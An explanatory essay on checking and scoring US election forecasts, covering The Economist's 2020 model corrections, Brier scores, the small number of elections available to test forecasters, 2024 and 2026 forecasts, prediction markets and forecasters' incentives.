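*The Economist* launched the forecast in June 2020. Months before the election, the model gave Biden a more than 90% chance of winning the Electoral College. The team doubted that anyone could be so sure so early, and some of the model's intervals also looked implausible. The team went through the code, ran more simulations and refitted the model with the polls from one state removed at a time.

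The team had put its data and code on GitHub, a website for sharing software, so outsiders could examine the model too. Users made 191 copies of the project, according to a listing of Gelman and Heidemanns's *State and national presidential election forecasting model* (2020). Broderick and colleagues report that outside readers found problems, which the team traced to bugs and conceptual mistakes in the model. The most important fault was in how the model expressed the correlations between states. After about two weeks of testing, *The Economist* released an improved model with a public correction note.

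The team also compared its forecasts with those of FiveThirtyEight, a rival site whose model Nate Silver built. Gelman found that in FiveThirtyEight's published simulations, the better Donald Trump did in Washington state, the worse he tended to do in Mississippi. A national polling error would push both results in the same direction, so he suspected that FiveThirtyEight also had a problem with correlations. Neither team could have seen this kind of fault by checking one state at a time, because each state's forecast can look sensible even when the combinations of state results don't.

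The team searched for bugs because a result surprised them. That helped, but they would have had less reason to look if the same faults had produced an unsurprising 75%. Open code offers some protection, because outside readers may find different results surprising.

### Fake polls and past elections

Before the launch, the team had tested the model on made-up data, using a simpler method related to simulation-based calibration. They fixed the model's main settings at reasonable values and simulated how opinion might move nationally and in each state. They then generated fake polls with the sample sizes and dates of the real 2016 polls, adding sampling error and other polling errors. They fitted the model to these polls and checked whether it roughly recovered the settings and the simulated movements in opinion.

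This test can expose a script that attaches polls to the wrong states or an algorithm that gets stuck. But like simulation-based calibration, it can't show whether a model fits the real world, so it couldn't have revealed that the assumed correlations were wrong for real voters.

Real elections provide a check on the model's assumptions. The team fitted the model to data from 2008, 2012 and 2016, and some early versions gave nonsensical results. Opinion trends varied too much from state to state, which showed that the model wasn't constraining them enough. Broderick and colleagues say that most of the months before the launch went into building and checking the model rather than coding or computing. Still, three elections provide only three examples of a national polling error, which is very little evidence about how large such errors can be or how they spread between states.

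Past polling errors are difficult to estimate, because a gap between an October poll and a November result may mean that people changed their minds. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) separates polling error from changes of opinion and concludes that earlier estimates of polling bias were too extreme by 10% for presidential elections and 25% for Senate elections. Forecasts that used the earlier estimates would therefore have been somewhat too uncertain.

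### How the 2020 forecast turned out

On election day in 2020, *The Economist* gave Biden a 97% chance of winning and FiveThirtyEight gave him 89%. He won, and the model picked the right winner in 48 of the 50 states, missing Florida and North Carolina. That was only three more than someone would have got by copying the 2016 map, because just five states changed sides between the two elections.

The margins were more informative. Biden did worse than the model predicted in almost every state. The polls overstated his share of the two-party vote by about 2.5 points, and so his lead over Trump by about 5 points. The popular and electoral vote margins still fell within the model's 90% intervals, because the model had a correlated error term that allowed for a shared polling error. But the model didn't predict the direction of that error, and Broderick and colleagues write that a correlated error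 term "is no substitute" for doing so.

The protection worked as far as it could, since a campaign that planned for the whole interval would have been prepared for a close election. Reading only the central forecast would have made a campaign too confident about Florida.

### How long it takes to judge a forecaster

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty. The most common one for elections is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if the candidate loses. If the candidate's true chance is 70%, that forecast scores 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 50% would average 0.25 and a forecast of 100% would average 0.30. A forecaster who wants the lowest average penalty should therefore report the probability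 she believes.

By this rule, *The Economist* did better than FiveThirtyEight in 2020, scoring 0.001 against 0.012. But both forecasts favoured the winner, so the more confident one would have scored better whether or not its confidence was justified.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) argue in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that there are far too few presidential elections to show which forecasts are reliable, and that finding out could take from decades to thousands of years. For example, suppose the favourite always has an 80% chance of winning, and one forecaster always says 80% while another always says 60%. The first has the better average score, by 0.04, but luck typically shifts the difference by about 0.16 in a single election. It would take about 64 elections, or 256 years, for the better forecaster's lead to reach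 twice its standard error.

Forecasters reply that they can check a forecast against much more than who won. They can compare predicted and actual vote shares in 50 states, as Broderick and colleagues did for 2020. A forecast that a candidate will get 52% of the vote is good if she gets 49.9% and poor if she gets 40%, although she loses either way. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood anticipated this reply, noting that errors in different states are related, so 50 states don't amount to 50 independent tests. If every pair of states has a correlation of 0.5, the average error over all 50 is about as uncertain as the average of only two independent errors. State results can still show whether a model ranks the states correctly, but they provide little evidence of whether it allows for a large enough national error. The size of that allowance largely determines the model's estimate of a candidate's probability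 of winning.

Silver (2026) bases trust in election forecasts on a long record over many kinds of race. In *How FLIPR forecasts the midterm elections*, he points out that some of the code in his congressional model dates from 2010 and that few rivals have lasted long enough to have a record. A midterm election has around 500 races for Congress and governor, and he says their errors are less closely related than those in a presidential election, so the record is informative. It is less clear which version of the model the record describes, since Silver has replaced nearly every component at some point and compares the model to the ship of Theseus. Success with his congressional or presidential model is also only indirect evidence about the other, because the presidential model relies almost entirely on polls by election day, while the congressional one gives polls and other information similar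 weight.

Conditions also change. Silver (2026) writes in *Everything is breaking Democrats’ way. Is it enough to win the Senate?* that even carefully designed models struggle to handle events like the 2020 pandemic and the replacement of a candidate in 2024. A model's record in ordinary elections, however long, would not show how it copes with such events.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood are right that we can't distinguish a good presidential forecast from a slightly worse one by election results alone. But experts can still have other grounds for preferring one. People found the correlation fault in *The Economist*'s model before anyone had voted, because they could see the assumption and work out what it implied.

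### A coin toss in 2024

The main models barely favoured either candidate in 2024. On election day, Silver's site and FiveThirtyEight, which Morris then ran, both gave Kamala Harris almost exactly a 50% chance of winning, and *The Economist* gave her 56%. Trump won the election and all seven of the most contested states. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins, so the result made almost no difference to the scores of the two even forecasts.

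The seven states were a better test of how the models treated shared errors. If each state had been an independent coin toss, Trump would have had a 1 in 128 chance of winning them all. He won all seven in about a fifth of Silver's simulations, more often than any other combination of results. Readers who looked only at the even odds might have expected a close finish, even though the simulations showed that one side could easily win all seven states.

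Before the 2026 midterms, Silver gave fundamentals more weight relative to polls, because party loyalty had become a better predictor of how people vote and the polls had done badly in several recent years. He also treated the national mood as more settled months before the vote. He says his team used AI coding tools to help audit every line of the 2022 code. Such an audit can find bugs, but readers have to take its results on trust, whereas they could check public code themselves.

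Morris started a new site, FiftyPlusOne, after FiveThirtyEight closed. Its model simulates the House and Senate together, so the errors in the two chambers stay related. Morris (2026) reports in *Democrats strongly favored to take the House, Senate tilts Democratic* that the first forecast, on 3 August, gave Democrats an 85% chance of winning the House, a 55% chance of winning the Senate and a just over 50% chance of winning both. If the two results were independent, the chance of winning both would have been 47%.

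### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. The table compares final forecasts, including two from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 76 cents corresponds roughly to a 76% chance. The last column is calculated from the Senate probability.

| Forecaster or market | Democrats win the House | Democrats win the Senate | Brier score for the Senate |
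|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Bulletin (Silver's site) | 96% | 82% | 0.03 |
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% | 0.04 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% | 0.06 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% | 0.06 |
| CNN | 92% | 71% | 0.08 |
| *The Economist* | 94% | 53% | 0.22 |

The CNN figures come from IBTimes UK's *Analyst Gives Democrats 92% Chance of Winning House, 71% of Taking Senate* (2026). *The Economist*'s figures come from its own pre-election article, *As voters head to the polls, Democrats bet that discontent*. The other figures come from Morris (2026), *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, in which one forecaster assesses its competitors.

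*The Economist* looks much worse than the rest on the Senate, mostly because of one assumption. Its 2020 model allowed for a polling error in either direction, but its 2026 model expected the polls to overstate the Democrats' lead by about a point, and by more in Republican states, because that had happened before. According to IBTimes UK, Republican Senate candidates in five of those states had beaten their final polls by an average of 4.1 points between 2018 and 2024.

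This time the polls missed in the other direction. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) found that they had understated the Democratic margin in 26 of 27 races for Senate or governor, by about 4 points on average. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to favour either party, the chance of at least 26 favouring the same party would have been about one in 2.4 million. If the polls had erred as they did in 2020 and Democrats had not won the Senate, *The Economist* would have scored 0.28 and Silver 0.67. The ranking therefore depends heavily on a polling error that every forecaster faced and that could have gone either way.

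Even the highest-ranked forecasts underestimated the size of the victory. FiftyPlusOne's median forecast was 53 Democratic senators. *Democrats win U.S. House, Senate in biggest incumbent-party defeat since Watergate* (Morris, 2026) puts the result at 55 or more, which was within the model's interval.

The cause of the polling miss matters for the next model. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, argues that most good pollsters reached a politically representative sample but misjudged which of those people would vote, especially if they relied on who had voted before. He runs a polling project whose final poll was closer to the result than most. If he is right, the error came from the pollsters' turnout models, whose output the forecaster receives as data, and not from the non-response that worried the 2020 team. A forecaster can publish all of her own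 code and still be unable to show readers how the pollsters modeled turnout.

### Rival models and markets

Comparing forecasts can reveal an odd assumption, as it did with FiveThirtyEight's correlations. In a pre-election article, *The Economist* explained that its estimates of the Democrats' chances in five Republican-leaning states were about 20 percentage points below Kalshi's prices, but that this gap corresponded to a difference of only about 2.5 points in the expected margin. An expert could then ask whether the polls were likely to be wrong by that much, which is easier to judge than whether 53% or 75% is the better probability.

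Agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence because they share many inputs. All the models use much the same polls. WVXU's *Prediction markets, polls took different paths to the right answers* (2026) reports that Decision Desk HQ, another forecaster, includes market prices in its model. CNN's analyst also used market data. Morris says that several competitors rely on FiftyPlusOne's stream of polling data. Traders in turn read the polls and the models.

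The markets' own accuracy figures are easy to misread. WGCU's *Prediction markets gambled on political bets for the general election* (2026) reports that Kalshi claimed 96.6% accuracy in House races, but most House districts are safe for one party. If 400 of the 435 are obvious, someone who tosses a coin for the other 35 will be right about 96% of the time overall. Single misses are just as easy to misread, because well-calibrated forecasts of 70% should fail three times in ten. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) reports that the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina lost after both Kalshi and Polymarket gave her a 70% chance.

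*The New York Times*, which had no forecast of its own in the contest, offers the most useful comparison. It found that the prediction markets did no better than the forecasting models for most of the campaign but did better close to election day, when polls had become stale (quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?*, 2026). A campaign deciding in August where to spend money would therefore have had little reason to prefer the markets, but a news editor planning for election night might have had one.

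Companies that grade their own forecasts tend to report good results. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives its own forecasters an average Brier score of 0.086 over 16 races and Polymarket 0.101. Morris reports that FiftyPlusOne's forecast of who would control Congress beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from the start of August. But those daily comparisons all depend on the same outcome. Because Democrats won both chambers, whichever forecast gave that outcome a higher probability on a given day scored better, so the 95 comparisons are closer to one result than to 95.

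### Reasons to sound sure, and reasons not to

Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) warn in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that incentives can shape how much uncertainty forecasters report, because calibration is hard to check. The Brier score rewards honesty on average, but being ranked first brings more attention than a good average. If several forecasters believe Democrats have a 94% chance and one of them says 98%, her expected score gets slightly worse, from 0.056 to 0.058, but she will finish ahead of the others 94% of the time. FiftyPlusOne's 98% may have been sincere, and no single election could show otherwise. But the site sells its forecasts to financial firms and political campaigns (Morris, 2026, *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*), so it gains from coming first.

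Forecasts score 0 only if every one was a correct 0% or 100%, so Morris is also wrong to write that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score 0. Readers who accept his description will mistake confidence for calibration, which strengthens forecasters' incentive to exaggerate their confidence.

Other incentives favour caution. In 2016 Sam Wang, a neuroscientist at Princeton, gave Hillary Clinton about a 99% chance of winning, and he later ate a cricket on television to keep a promise about the result. Forecasters who say 55% rarely have to apologise. Campbell (2026) observes in *While Democrats are celebrating, pollsters are breathing sighs of relief* that pollsters and analysts hedged their final assessments in 2026 because of their record in recent elections. Caution can also be sincere. *The Economist*'s 53% was unusually cautious, but the magazine stated the assumption behind it before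 the vote, so readers could judge the forecast by its reasoning and not only by the result.

An outsider can't observe a forecaster's motives, but open code makes it harder for the forecaster to adjust a number quietly. Open code protects trust only if competent people read it, and the 2020 forecast attracted such readers partly because it was famous. Published corrections also help during a campaign, because if Biden's chance of winning falls from one day to the next, readers need to know whether voters changed their minds or the forecasters fixed a bug.

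How a forecast presents its uncertainty also affects what people do with it. If a candidate's forecast vote share is 52%, with a standard error of 2 points, the candidate has about an 84% chance of winning. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, found that people who saw a probability of winning were more certain of the result than people who saw the expected vote share, and that some confused the two. Showing both figures would help, though readers still couldn't learn from them which assumptions matter.

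Silver publishes three versions of his forecast, one based as far as possible on polls alone, one that adds fundamentals and one that also adds expert ratings. A reader can see how much each addition changes the result. All three versions depend on the same polls, so the forecaster could also show the chance of winning if the polls are off by 4 points in each direction. A campaign manager with those two numbers could decide whether to keep spending in a state that looked safe, without knowing which way the polls would miss.
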